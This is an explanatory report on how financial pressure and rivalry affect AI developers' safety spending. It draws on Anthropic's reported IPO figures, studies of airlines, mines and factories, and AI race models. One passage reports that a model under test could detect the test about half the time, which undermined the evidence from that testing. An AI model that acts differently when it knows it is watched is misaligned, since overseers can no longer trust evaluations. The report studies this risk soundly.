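# Safety investment by AI developers and governments under financial pressure

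## What safety investment is and how financial pressure reaches it

Safety investment is what an organisation gives up to lower the risk from AI systems. It can be money, staff, computing power, time or forgone revenue. AI developers make these investments, as do governments, which fund testing centres and research. The developers that matter most are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which train the most capable general AI models.

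Some people inside those companies consider the risk extreme. At Anthropic, Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, which is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. He puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. But these companies also have to satisfy investors, keep up with rivals and pay very large bills for computing power, and governments have to follow budget rules.

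### The parts of safety investment

Staff are the most familiar part of safety investment. At Anthropic, about 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, do research and engineering work at any one time. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reported that a monitoring system passes around 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers. The reviewers' salaries are safety investment. Safety investment also includes compute, the chips and data-centre capacity that developers use to train and run models. An hour of chip time used to study a model's internal workings can't be used to train its successor.

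Testing time is the period between finishing a model and releasing it, when people probe it for dangerous behaviour, as researchers did with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Security means protecting models and data from theft. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* highlights the company's warning to investors that hostile actors might seek jobs there under false identities. Background checks on applicants cost money but don't improve the product.

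Delays and cancellations are the parts of safety investment that financial accounts show least well. Anthropic postponed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), but sales delayed by such a decision don't appear on any invoice. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the commentator thezvi, reviews an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claims that the company has many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The claim is plausible, but it comes from an interested party and includes no figure.

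### Four kinds of financial pressure

Financial pressure can be a shortage of cash, the demands of investors, the cost of keeping up with rivals, or a squeeze on public budgets. A shortage of cash does not describe Anthropic's situation well. Anthropic's accounts are unusually informative because AI is its whole business and it filed a prospectus for a public sale of shares on 26 October 2026, before listing on Nasdaq on 19 November. The table gives figures from the prospectus, as reported by the Indian Express and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

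| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Compute for training, research and internal use (estimate, at least) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Operating loss | $2.14 billion | $0.69 billion |

Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold in a year while its compute costs nearly quadrupled. In the third quarter, revenue reached $16.96 billion, but the company had an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its net losses for the first half were much larger, at $80.7 billion, but most of that was a non-cash accounting charge on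 notes that convert into shares. By the end of June, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion in total and still held about $131.7 billion of it, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The share sale then raised roughly $79.4 billion more.

Anthropic's future spending commitments have grown even faster. The Tech Portal puts its committed purchases and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Anthropic's run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $68 billion on third-quarter figures, so the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at that pace. Reuters gave a total of at least $518 billion over a decade, based on an earlier confidential prospectus, and MarketWatch gave up to $807 billion, which includes conditional deals. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing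 Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cautions that the Reuters and MarketWatch totals were calculated on different bases.

Anthropic either cannot cancel about 80% of the spending in the Reuters estimate or must pay for it even if it does not use the capacity. This is the detail in the estimate most relevant to safety, because if revenue fell short, the company would have to find savings elsewhere, including in wages and research. That is a risk for later years and did not cause anything Anthropic did in 2025 or 2026.

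OpenAI has also filed confidentially for a share sale, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the sale will not happen this year. The public therefore has no comparable prospectus from the largest rival.

Investors' demands are a newer pressure on Anthropic. Before the listing, SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* raised the prospect that analysts may judge a listed company slow and too safe if it holds back a model while a competitor releases a stronger one. The pressure also depends on market conditions. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reported that worries about capital spending and investors' wish for returns had already slowed the rally in AI shares, and *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported that US share indexes stood at seven-month lows on the day of the debut. Other shareholders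 cannot vote down the safety budget by themselves, because Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes, but they can sell their shares. A lower share price would make the next round of capital more expensive and reduce the value of employees' holdings.

Competition between developers has so far been the strongest source of financial pressure on safety investment. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) calls this decision expensive, arguing that in each week of such a pause, rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and the best researchers. Anthropic's prospectus fits her argument. On thezvi's reading, the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless its AI took on the work of building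 better AI, and that it would slow down only together with the rest of the industry.

Governments mostly face the remaining pressure, tight public budgets. A state testing centre has no customers whose payments grow with its workload, and it competes for money with all of its department's other programmes. Governments also face pressure from rivalry, though this is less about money. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, argued in September 2026 that America cannot pause because China would not.

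### Why safety spending is easy to cut

Managers who must save money quickly look for spending they can cut without doing harm this year, and safety spending often qualifies. Pausing a training run delays work by weeks immediately, whereas the accident it might prevent lies in the future and may never have happened anyway, so even a successful precaution has no visible result. Direct tests can also be inconclusive. Rodriguez reports that researchers who examined Astra found that around half the time the model could detect that it was in a test, so its good behaviour in those tests was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

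The benefits of safety investment also extend well beyond the company that pays for it. Anthropic told investors in a filing that a serious incident involving any developer's frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A developer therefore pays the full cost of its own precautions but shares the benefits with its competitors, and their carelessness can still harm it.

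Growth can put pressure on safety spending, as a slump can, because it can raise the revenue a developer gives up when it uses compute for safety research. Anthropic treats its compute as a single pool for every kind of work, and customers want more of it than the company has, so any chip used for safety research could be earning money instead. Anthropic's revenue for each dollar spent on serving customers, calculated from the figures in the table, rose from about $1.14 in the first half of 2025 to about $6.85 a year later. These are averages, and the next customer might well pay less than the last. Still, they suggest that the sales lost by using a chip for safety research rose steeply during a year in which the company's finances improved.

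But safety spending can also benefit the developer, sometimes quickly. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and he says other companies then become much more interested in that practice. A developer may also lose customers if its model causes a scandal. Self-interest should therefore sustain the precautions that buyers and job applicants notice, such as a filter that blocks obvious misuse. It gives much weaker support to research on dangers that have not yet appeared, and that research is most at risk when budgets are tight.

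### Four ways to measure it

Absolute spending, the simplest measure, is the number of dollars or chip hours that went to safety. The safety share is that amount divided by a stated total, such as all compute or all research spending. Working capacity is the staff, model access and published output that the money buys. The fourth measure is whether the organisation kept its promises.

The four can point in different directions, as an invented company shows.

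| Invented company | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All research spending | $1,000 million | $4,000 million |
| Safety spending | $100 million | $200 million |
| Safety share | 10% | 5% |
| Cost of one safety researcher, with compute | $1 million | $2 million |
| Safety researchers | 100 | 100 |

The company's safety spending has doubled, but safety's share of the research budget has halved, so two accurate descriptions of the company could leave opposite impressions. The safety team is no bigger than before because researchers and chips have become more expensive. The company would have kept a promise to spend at least $100 million a year on safety, but broken a promise to spend a tenth of its research budget on it.

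Whether the absolute amount spent on safety or its share of total spending matters more depends on how the risk grows. The absolute amount is the better guide for safety work that is close to a fixed task, such as running a set of tests on each new model. The share is the better guide where more capable models bring new hazards that someone must first understand, because a safety team of constant size falls behind. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar concern about AI that does AI research, because existing data, mostly test scores, do not show whether such automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. The paper proposes regular metrics to fill this gap, including the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour.

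An early estimate of safety investment came from researchers at Georgetown University, who counted published papers and found that safety made up about 2% of AI research worldwide, according to Semafor's 2024 report *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. The share was 5% among papers by American authors between 2017 and 2021, and 1% for China. The number of safety papers still more than quadrupled between 2017 and 2022. The count depended on judgements about what belongs under safety, and it missed work that companies didn't publish. OpenAI did not appear as a major contributor to AI research, which probably reflects its publishing habits more than its spending.

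### What developers have disclosed

The most specific public figure for the share of a frontier developer's research compute that goes to safety comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a set of statistics about the company's own research published in September 2026. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work, as did 12% of the compute used for research that AI itself carried out, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* for Reuters. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) dates the week to 13–20 July and lists alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and evaluations among the safety work.

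Anthropic calls the figures conservative because it counted as capability work any compute that advanced safety and capability equally. It also says compute is an imperfect measure, since some safety research relies more on people than on chips. Both points are fair and suggest that the true safety effort is larger than the figures show. But Anthropic chose the week and defined the categories itself, and one week cannot show a trend. It says it will publish such figures regularly and let outside evaluators monitor them, which would help with both problems.

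If the July share had held throughout the first half of 2026, and if Anthropic's research compute matched the $5.93 billion in the table, safety research would have used about $360 million of computing in those six months. That is about 4% of the whole compute bill and 2% of revenue. This figure is a guess at one part of the safety budget, since it leaves out salaries, security and delayed releases. It also can't be used to determine whether Anthropic's safety share has risen or fallen. According to Tom's Hardware, research and development costs grew about fivefold over the year, so safety spending would have had to grow just as fast to keep its share.

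Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 adds little to this. Tom's Hardware lists its three main costs as serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Safety is not one of them, and Anthropic does not disclose how it divides compute between training, research and serving. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) commits the company to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI, but sets no minimum for safety spending. The filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks and gives investors much less information about what the company spends to prevent them.

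### When a cut counts as a self-interested retreat

A retreat occurs when an organisation spends less on safety than it promised, or weakens the promise, after keeping it has become costly. Self-interest is a good explanation for a retreat if the promise was clear, the organisation gained by retreating, and other explanations fit the facts less well. For example, the organisation may have found a better plan, seen new evidence about the risk, or responded to a change in official policy.

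The requirement of clarity alone excludes many commitments. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to have confidence in its systems' safety. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes his message: "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." The promise includes no sum or date, and Anthropic itself judges when it has enough confidence, so an outsider could hardly prove a breach. OpenAI's earlier promise at least included a quantity, a fifth of its compute.

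Records show a company's gains and losses from a decision more often than its motive. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, follows an exchange in which the critic Nathan Calvin listed, among other things, Anthropic's compute deals and its abandonment of a commitment to slow down or stop on its own. Amodei responded by listing choices that had involved some loss for the company, such as delaying a model called Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He added that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each of these choices. He is right, and a company can also usually offer a public-spirited reason for weakening a safety commitment.

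The replacement for an old promise is therefore better evidence of why an organisation changed it than the reasons the organisation gives. If the replacement costs about as much and is as binding, the organisation plausibly changed its mind about the best plan. If it is cheaper, less binding and introduced just as the old promise comes due, self-interest is the more likely explanation, even if everyone involved sincerely believes in the new plan.

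## What a shortage of cash does to safety: airlines, mines and factories

Frontier AI developers have no long record of accidents, and none has yet been through a slump, so the best evidence on how a shortage of cash affects safety comes from older industries. American factories, airlines and mines have reported injuries and accidents to regulators for decades, and economists have matched those reports to company accounts. Most of the studies find that firms become somewhat less safe when money is short, though a few find no effect. Some of the clearest damage occurs at firms that have money but are trying to raise output or meet a profit target.

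### Debt, cash and workplace injuries

The broadest study, *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016), matches injury records from a yearly government survey to the accounts of the companies that owned the workplaces. Its sample covers 25,380 workplaces and 2,251 firms between 2002 and 2009, with an average of about four injuries a year per 100 employees.

A firm pays for new equipment, training and supervision with its own cash or outside money. If it is short of both, it may turn down a safety measure that would eventually pay for itself, because the returns are slow and hard to measure. Safety managers repeatedly told Cohn and Wardlaw that budgets were an obstacle.

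To test this, they compared each workplace with itself over time, so that lasting differences between workplaces, such as a dangerous production process, could not explain the result. They also accounted for yearly changes in each industry and state. When a firm's debt was higher by 22% of its assets (one standard deviation, a measure of the usual spread between firms), its injury rate the following year was 5.6% higher, and its rate of injuries that kept the worker off the job for at least a day was 6.5% higher. For an average workplace, this means roughly one more injury a year for every 430 employees. This change is small, but it is larger than earlier estimates of how much an inspection ending in a fine changes injury rates.

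Firms' past debt predicted injuries but their future debt did not, which makes it less likely that accidents were causing the debt. The results for cash were weaker. Firms with more cash had fewer injuries, but the link disappeared in comparisons of the same workplace over time.

Debt and injuries could still share a cause, such as poor management. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore studied three events, unrelated to safety, that changed how much cash firms had, and compared affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones. The table gives the change in injuries for a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow.

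| Event | Effect on cash | Change in injuries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday on foreign profits, 2004 | More for firms with profits abroad | 8.7% lower | Less certain when the comparison is within one industry |
| Credit freeze, 2007–08 | Less for firms with debt falling due | 11.9% higher | Injury trends already differed before the freeze |
| Oil price swings, 2002–09 | More for oil companies' other businesses when prices rose | 8.4% lower | Only 150 affected workplaces, from 19 firms |

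Each experiment has a flaw, and the effect sizes are rough because they rely on estimates of how much cash each event moved. But a firm's exposure to one event was almost unrelated to its exposure to the others, so the three count as separate tests, and their effects were all in the same direction. The response was also stronger in firms with more debt in the two cases where this was tested. It is hard to think of one hidden factor that would produce all of these results.

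An earlier study by Filer and Golbe (2003) found the opposite, that firms with more debt had fewer violations of workplace safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the study used a small sample and did not compare each firm with itself over time. They add that a firm can save money in ways that raise the risk of injury without breaking a rule. This last point is the most persuasive, because an inspector can cite a firm for a missing guard rail more easily than for a tired crew.

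Lenders can add to the pressure directly. A loan usually has conditions, and breaking one gives the lender a say in how the borrower runs its business. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) presents evidence that workplace safety declines after such breaches, and attributes the decline to the cost-cutting that creditors demand.

### Airline profits and accidents

Airlines are a harder test, because a crash can ruin an airline's reputation and its own pilots are on board. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She related each airline's accidents to its operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating expenses) in the previous year. She adjusted for the airline's flight lengths, experience and foreign routes, and for the general improvement of aviation over time.

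An increase of 7.6 percentage points in the margin, again one standard deviation, was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. This first estimate is just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. When Rose compared each airline with its own average, the estimated effect was larger and more precise, which is evidence against the idea that good managers simply produce both profits and safety.

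The effect came mainly from smaller airlines. For the six largest, including American, Delta and United, Rose found no clear link between profits and accidents. The contrast is clearer in her data on incidents, hazardous events that stop short of an accident, because they are much more common. Between 1981 and 1986, small airlines reported 4% to 8% fewer incidents for each extra percentage point of profit margin, while large airlines reported more incidents when their profits were higher. These figures should be treated with some caution because airlines differ in how honestly they report incidents. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise outside money, or that federal inspectors may leave them less room to cut back on safety.

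*Financial Influences on Airline Safety* (Rose, 1987) reports that earlier research, including Golbe's 1986 study of American airlines before deregulation and work by Graham and Bowes in 1979, found hardly any support for the claim that lower profits make airlines less safe. Rose also found no effect in data on profits and accidents for the industry as a whole. Accidents per departure fell by about 6.4% a year between 1955 and 1986, mostly because of better technology, and deregulation in 1978 did not interrupt the decline.

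These results conflict less than they seem to. The average airline in the 1990 study had 1.3 accidents a year and a fatal one about every six years, so detecting a 7% change takes a great deal of data. When Rose limited her sample to ten-year periods, the estimated effect kept its direction but its margin of error doubled. Golbe's short series could therefore have missed an effect of the size Rose later found. There may also have been no such effect among the large domestic airlines Golbe studied, as Rose's results for large carriers suggest.

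### Booms and profit targets

More money does not always make a firm safer. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) examines American metal mines, whose income depends on world prices that no single mine controls. When the price of a mine's metal rose, injuries and breaches of safety rules both increased substantially. At a higher price, each hour spent on repairs or training instead of production costs a mine more in lost sales.

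But when an event gave a mine extra cash without changing the value of its output, injuries fell. Cohn and Wardlaw's finding therefore holds in metal mining too, though the effect of a boom usually outweighs the effect of extra cash. AI developers face the same trade-off with compute when customer demand grows.

Profit targets can also endanger workers. Stock-market analysts forecast public companies' earnings, and a company's share price can drop if its earnings fall just short. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared injuries at firms that met or just beat these forecasts with those at firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. In data for 2002 to 2011, about one worker in 24 was hurt at the first group of firms and one in 27 at the others, according to OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*.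 After adjustment for other differences between firms, injury rates were 5% to 15% higher in the first group.

Caskey and Ozel found that these firms had raised employees' workloads and made unusual cuts to discretionary expenses, which managers can trim at short notice. Either could cause injuries. The firms had not necessarily run out of money, and many were probably a few cents a share away from an earnings target. Their managers may not have meant to trade safety for earnings. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), the pair's summary of the research, suggests that managers and workers may not realise how a push for output leads to injuries.

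Madsen's study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 fits this pattern. It found that airlines are safest when their results are far above or far below those of their recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. Each 10% of distance from the profit goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. This is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that poorer airlines are more dangerous. However, Rose measured the level of profit, while Madsen measured the distance from a goal, and managers who can still reach a goal have more reason to cut corners than those who have already missed it by a wide margin.

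### Coal mines after a share listing

Selling shares to the public can relieve a shortage of cash but also exposes managers to shareholders who know little about daily operations. Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, examined what happened at American coal mines when a listed company bought them or their owner went public. Their data cover 4,257 mines, with safety violations from 1993 to 2018 and deaths from 1985 to 2018. They compared each mine before and after the change, which holds its geology and basic design constant.

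Total violations rose, but not by a statistically significant amount after adjusting for changes in production and staffing. Federal inspectors grade each violation by how likely it is to cause an accident. Violations in the lowest category rose by 57%, while the more dangerous categories showed no significant increase. The paper concludes that listed companies took calculated risks with unlikely accidents and were not generally reckless.

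Gilje and Wittry estimate that mine deaths rose by about 440% of the sample average under public ownership. The average was only 0.022 deaths per mine a year, so the increase amounts to about one additional death a year for every ten mines. Accidents that killed a single miner show a rise of 330%, so a few disasters do not explain the increase. The sample also leaves out the worst recent disaster, the 2010 explosion at Upper Big Branch that killed 29 miners, because regulators had listed that mine as a joint venture.

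Output per hour of work rose by 13.2%, and violations increased mainly in the mines with the largest gains in productivity. The whole effect came from years when coal prices were falling. The paper's explanation is that shareholders can't easily tell whether low profits are due to bad luck or bad management, so managers push for output to protect their jobs. If so, a shortage of income and pressure from investors do the most harm when they occur together.

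The study is limited because listed companies choose which mines to buy, and no event assigned mines to public or private owners at random. It is also a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. In the abstract of their June 2022 revision, Gilje and Wittry no longer describe the decline in safety as dramatic, though they keep the main finding. They cite supporting evidence from a study of private equity buyouts, which found that workplaces became safer after investors took listed companies private. Buyouts usually add debt, so that result is hard to reconcile with the evidence on debt, unless relief from stock market pressure outweighed the effect of borrowing.

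Chen and Wittry (2025), in *Production and Externalities*, offer a related explanation. As ownership spreads among more shareholders, each finds it harder to monitor the managers, and firms rely more on performance pay, which rewards production without penalizing harm to others. In American coal mines, they found that dispersed ownership led to 11% more production and 33% more safety violations.

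### Texas City

Budget targets can weaken safety even at a company with plenty of cash, as the explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City shows. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through an old vent stack and its vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180.

The US Chemical Safety Board concluded in 2007 that BP's senior executives had weakened safety at the refinery by cutting costs, failing to invest and putting pressure on staff to produce. BP had set targets of cutting the budget by 25% in 1999 and by another 25% in 2005, although much of the equipment was in disrepair. It had also reduced the number of operators and their training. According to Cohn and Wardlaw, the board put part of the blame on an explicit decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve.

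The Texas City refinery explosion is better evidence of how budget cuts can cause a disaster than of how often they do. Investigators who work backwards from an explosion will nearly always find some cost saving that made it more likely, and other refineries with tight budgets did not explode.

The board also criticised BP for relying on its low rate of personal injuries as a sign that the refinery was safe. Managers can learn little from falls and cut hands about whether a tower will overflow. Most of the research has the same limitation, because it measures everyday injuries, which a company could reduce while the risk of a catastrophe grew.

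### The judgment-proof problem

A lack of money limits what a firm can spend on safety, and it can also limit what the firm has to lose. In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell described the second effect as the judgment-proof problem. A court can order a firm to pay for all the harm it causes, but the firm cannot lose more than it owns, and limited liability normally protects its shareholders' other property. The victims or the public bear any harm beyond the firm's assets.

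The value of a safety programme to society is the reduction in the chance of an accident multiplied by the loss it would cause. Its value to the firm is the same reduction multiplied by the loss or by the firm's assets, whichever is smaller. A programme that lowers the chance of a $10 billion loss by 2 percentage points is worth $200 million to society and to any firm with at least $10 billion in assets, but only $40 million to a firm with $2 billion.

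If the programme costs $100 million, the smaller firm does better by refusing it, even though it could afford the programme and the public would gain $200 million. If the possible loss were $100 billion, the programme would be worth $2 billion to society but still only $40 million to the firm. Insurance and money set aside in advance can narrow the gap between the firm's benefit and society's.

Firms close to bankruptcy have the weakest reason to be careful. Rose explained in her 1987 paper that an airline in this position might cut maintenance and gamble that no accident happens before it recovers, because its shareholders have little left to lose. She added that it might not, because bankruptcy is itself costly and a failing airline often hopes that a rival will buy it, which a crash would make less likely. Dionne and colleagues (1997), as Cohn and Wardlaw summarise them, found some evidence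 that debt affects airline accidents, but only among airlines that owed more than they owned. This closely fits the theory that airlines gamble on safety when their shareholders have little left to lose.

### What carries over to AI developers

The basic reason for cutting safety is that the savings are immediate, while the benefits of safety spending come later. This applies to AI at least as strongly as to factories. Outsiders also have trouble seeing the cuts. Cohn and Wardlaw could find no systematic figures on safety spending because companies generally don't track it, and Anthropic's prospectus doesn't list it separately either.

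Researchers cannot use injury and accident rates to measure AI safety as they do in these industries. Workplace injuries happen every day and employers must record them, so researchers can detect a change of 5%. Severe AI accidents are too rare for anyone to calculate a meaningful yearly rate. Rose needed three decades of data from 35 airlines to find her effect, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models. A harmful cut at one of them might not show up in accident statistics until a disaster occurred. The inspectors' grading of unlikely hazards in coal mines is a more useful model, because it showed a change in risk before anyone was hurt. The law requires federal inspectors to visit each underground mine at least four times a year, but frontier developers face no comparable inspections.

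AI developers also differ from factories and airlines in whom they put at risk. A factory pays for some of the harm it does to its workers, through higher wages, insurance premiums and lost production. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate, with many assumptions, that each injury costs the firm about $99,000. Even so, firms with tight finances let injuries rise. Airline passengers can choose another carrier. The people whom a severe AI accident would harm may never have dealt with the developer, so they cannot ask for higher pay or take their business elsewhere. This gives a developer less reason to protect them than a factory has to protect its workers.

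The judgment-proof problem is less severe for larger companies. Anthropic's shares were worth about $2 trillion when it listed, so its owners could lose far more from an accident that a court traced to the company than the owners of a small developer with a similar model could. Their incentive to prevent accidents would weaken if the share price collapsed. No company is worth enough to cover the damages from an accident that killed a large part of humanity, and such an accident might leave nobody to bring a lawsuit.

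The research on share listings and earnings forecasts is the most relevant to Anthropic now, and to OpenAI if its planned share sale goes ahead. The coal studies suggest that the founders' control of Anthropic's votes could help by making managers less afraid of being fired after a bad quarter. The evidence on debt matters more for later years, because in a slump Anthropic's fixed payments for computing power would act much like loan interest.

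## How rivalry changes spending on safety: models and an experiment

A developer with plenty of cash may still spend too little on safety, because its rivals share the benefit and may overtake it in the meantime. Developers disclose too little about their safety budgets for anyone to measure this effect directly, so most of the research uses economic models. One experiment had people play an AI race game for money.

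### A loss that three developers share

Suppose a serious accident at any one of three equally large developers would cost the three a total of $10 billion through lost sales and stricter regulation. Each can run a safety programme that costs $100 million and lowers the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points. One programme reduces the group's expected losses by $200 million, but each developer's share of that is only about $67 million. A developer that paid for the programme alone would lose about $33 million, so none does. This obstacle differs from the judgment-proof problem because all three developers could pay for the accident.

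The result changes if all three developers agree to run the programme. Each then pays $100 million and receives $200 million in benefits, a third from its own programme and the rest from the other two. But each developer would do even better if it left the agreement while the others stayed.

| Rivals running the programme | Developer's gain if it runs the programme | Developer's gain if it does not |
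|---|---|---|
| None | −$33 million | $0 |
| One | $33 million | $67 million |
| Two | $100 million | $133 million |

A developer that drops the programme gains $33 million whatever its rivals do, and its rivals lose a total of $133 million. The agreement will last only if the members can detect a cut and make it cost the defector more than $33 million. Cuts are hard to detect when safety spending doesn't appear in company accounts.

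The problem gets worse if the programme also delays a product and $50 million of profit moves to the other two developers during the delay. The programme then costs the developer $150 million and still brings it only $67 million. The cost to all three together is still $100 million, because the other two gain the profit that the first one loses. If an agreement delayed all three equally, no customers would move.

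Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built an early formal model of this kind of race in "Racing to the Precipice" (2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can move faster by taking fewer precautions. The chance of disaster depends on the precautions of the winner, which may have won by taking fewer of them. The danger can grow when more teams join or when the teams are more hostile to each other. It also grows when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. This is surprising because people often recommend openness as a remedy for races. The model shows the direction of the incentive but doesn't estimate its size for real companies.

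### Gan's model of the race

Gan (2026) attempts such an estimate in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. His model has three developers, each dividing its compute among serving customers, capability research (which makes models more powerful) and safety research. In the baseline, 45% goes to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research. Anthropic's figures for July 2026 imply a similar safety share, roughly 4% of all compute.

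The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Research speeds up during this period because better AI systems help with it. If the whole period takes 18 months, the second half of the progress takes about three months.

During this period a developer could lose control of its AI, with catastrophic results. Part of the danger builds up each month that a powerful model is in use, and the rest builds up with each advance, when developers train a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both dangers at every later stage. With the baseline share, a year of research cuts the later danger by about 64%. Slowing down gives developers more time to learn before each advance, but it also keeps them exposed for longer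 at each stage. With Gan's numbers, the extra knowledge reduces the danger more than the longer exposure increases it.

The developers compete for commercial leadership, which accounts for half of the industry's value at the end of the period. A developer that arrives one year before two rivals who arrive together has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three when all three arrive together. If all three arrived a month earlier, their odds would not change.

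A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all three. Each developer considers only its own loss, so it counts only a third of the harm it adds by moving faster, just as a developer in the shared-loss example counted $67 million out of $200 million.

Gan combines these forces to calculate how much danger an extra month of delay must remove before a developer will accept it. He measures danger by adding up the monthly risk over the whole period, so a risk of 1% a month for a year counts as 12%, equivalent to an 11% chance of catastrophe. A month's delay lowers a racing developer's expected payoff by about 2.75%, of which 0.25% comes from receiving the money later and 2.5% from worse odds of winning the prize. Because the developer counts only a third of the harm, the delay must remove three times as much danger, about 8.3%, to be worthwhile.

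For any number of developers N, the threshold is N × r + (N − 1) × κ × π, where r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ is the effect of a month's head start on the odds (7.5%), and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value (a half). A common rule that sets the same speed for all developers lowers the threshold to r alone, because someone wins the prize at any common speed and the rule takes into account all of the harm to the developers. The industry would then accept a month of delay that removed only 0.25% of danger, which is 33 times lower than the threshold for three developers without the rule.

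### Speed limits and safety shares

The table gives Gan's main results for three developers that each spend 5% of their compute on safety.

| Situation | Compute used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

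The full common rule is so strict that it would almost stop capability research, and progress would come mainly from the growing stock of chips. The version that allows at most a year's delay is closer to what a government might consider, but it would remove much less of the risk.

A government could instead leave speed alone and require every developer to spend more on safety. Gan tests this as well.

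| Safety share of all compute | Capability research when racing | Catastrophe when racing | Catastrophe under a common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

When every developer devotes five times as large a share of its compute to safety, the chance of catastrophe falls by about 21 percentage points. A shared rule on speed lowers it by 69 points without increasing the safety share. The higher safety share achieves less partly because developers respond to the lower danger by racing faster. They also speed up when safety research becomes more productive. A 25% improvement in productivity would reduce the risk from 75% to 63% if their speed stayed the same, but because they race faster, the risk falls only to 66%.

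This response is probably too strong in the model. With a safety share of 25%, racing developers put all their remaining compute into capability research and none into serving customers. They can do this because Gan excludes revenue during the takeoff period from their payoff. A real developer needs revenue to pay its bills, so it could not shift its compute so freely.

Leaving out revenue also limits what the model can explain about safety budgets. Compute used for customers has no value to these developers, so they would move it into safety if they could choose their safety share. Gan therefore fixes the share. His model explains well why developers might go too fast, but not why a developer under financial pressure would cut its safety team.

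### How much depends on the inputs

Gan assumed the 18 months and the 75%. He took both from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which chose them by judgement. He also assumed that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The model produced only the figures for the other situations, such as the 69 months, and they depend on these illustrative inputs.

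The most important input is the level of danger. Surveys of AI researchers give typical estimates of 5% to 10% for a catastrophe, far below 75%, although those estimates don't assume a takeoff at full speed. Gan repeats the analysis with a 25% chance of catastrophe when racing. A common rule then lowers that chance to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 points instead of 69, so the case for the rule is weaker but still substantial. If the chance when racing is below about 12%, the model no longer works as intended, because developers would exceed the assumed speed even without a prize.

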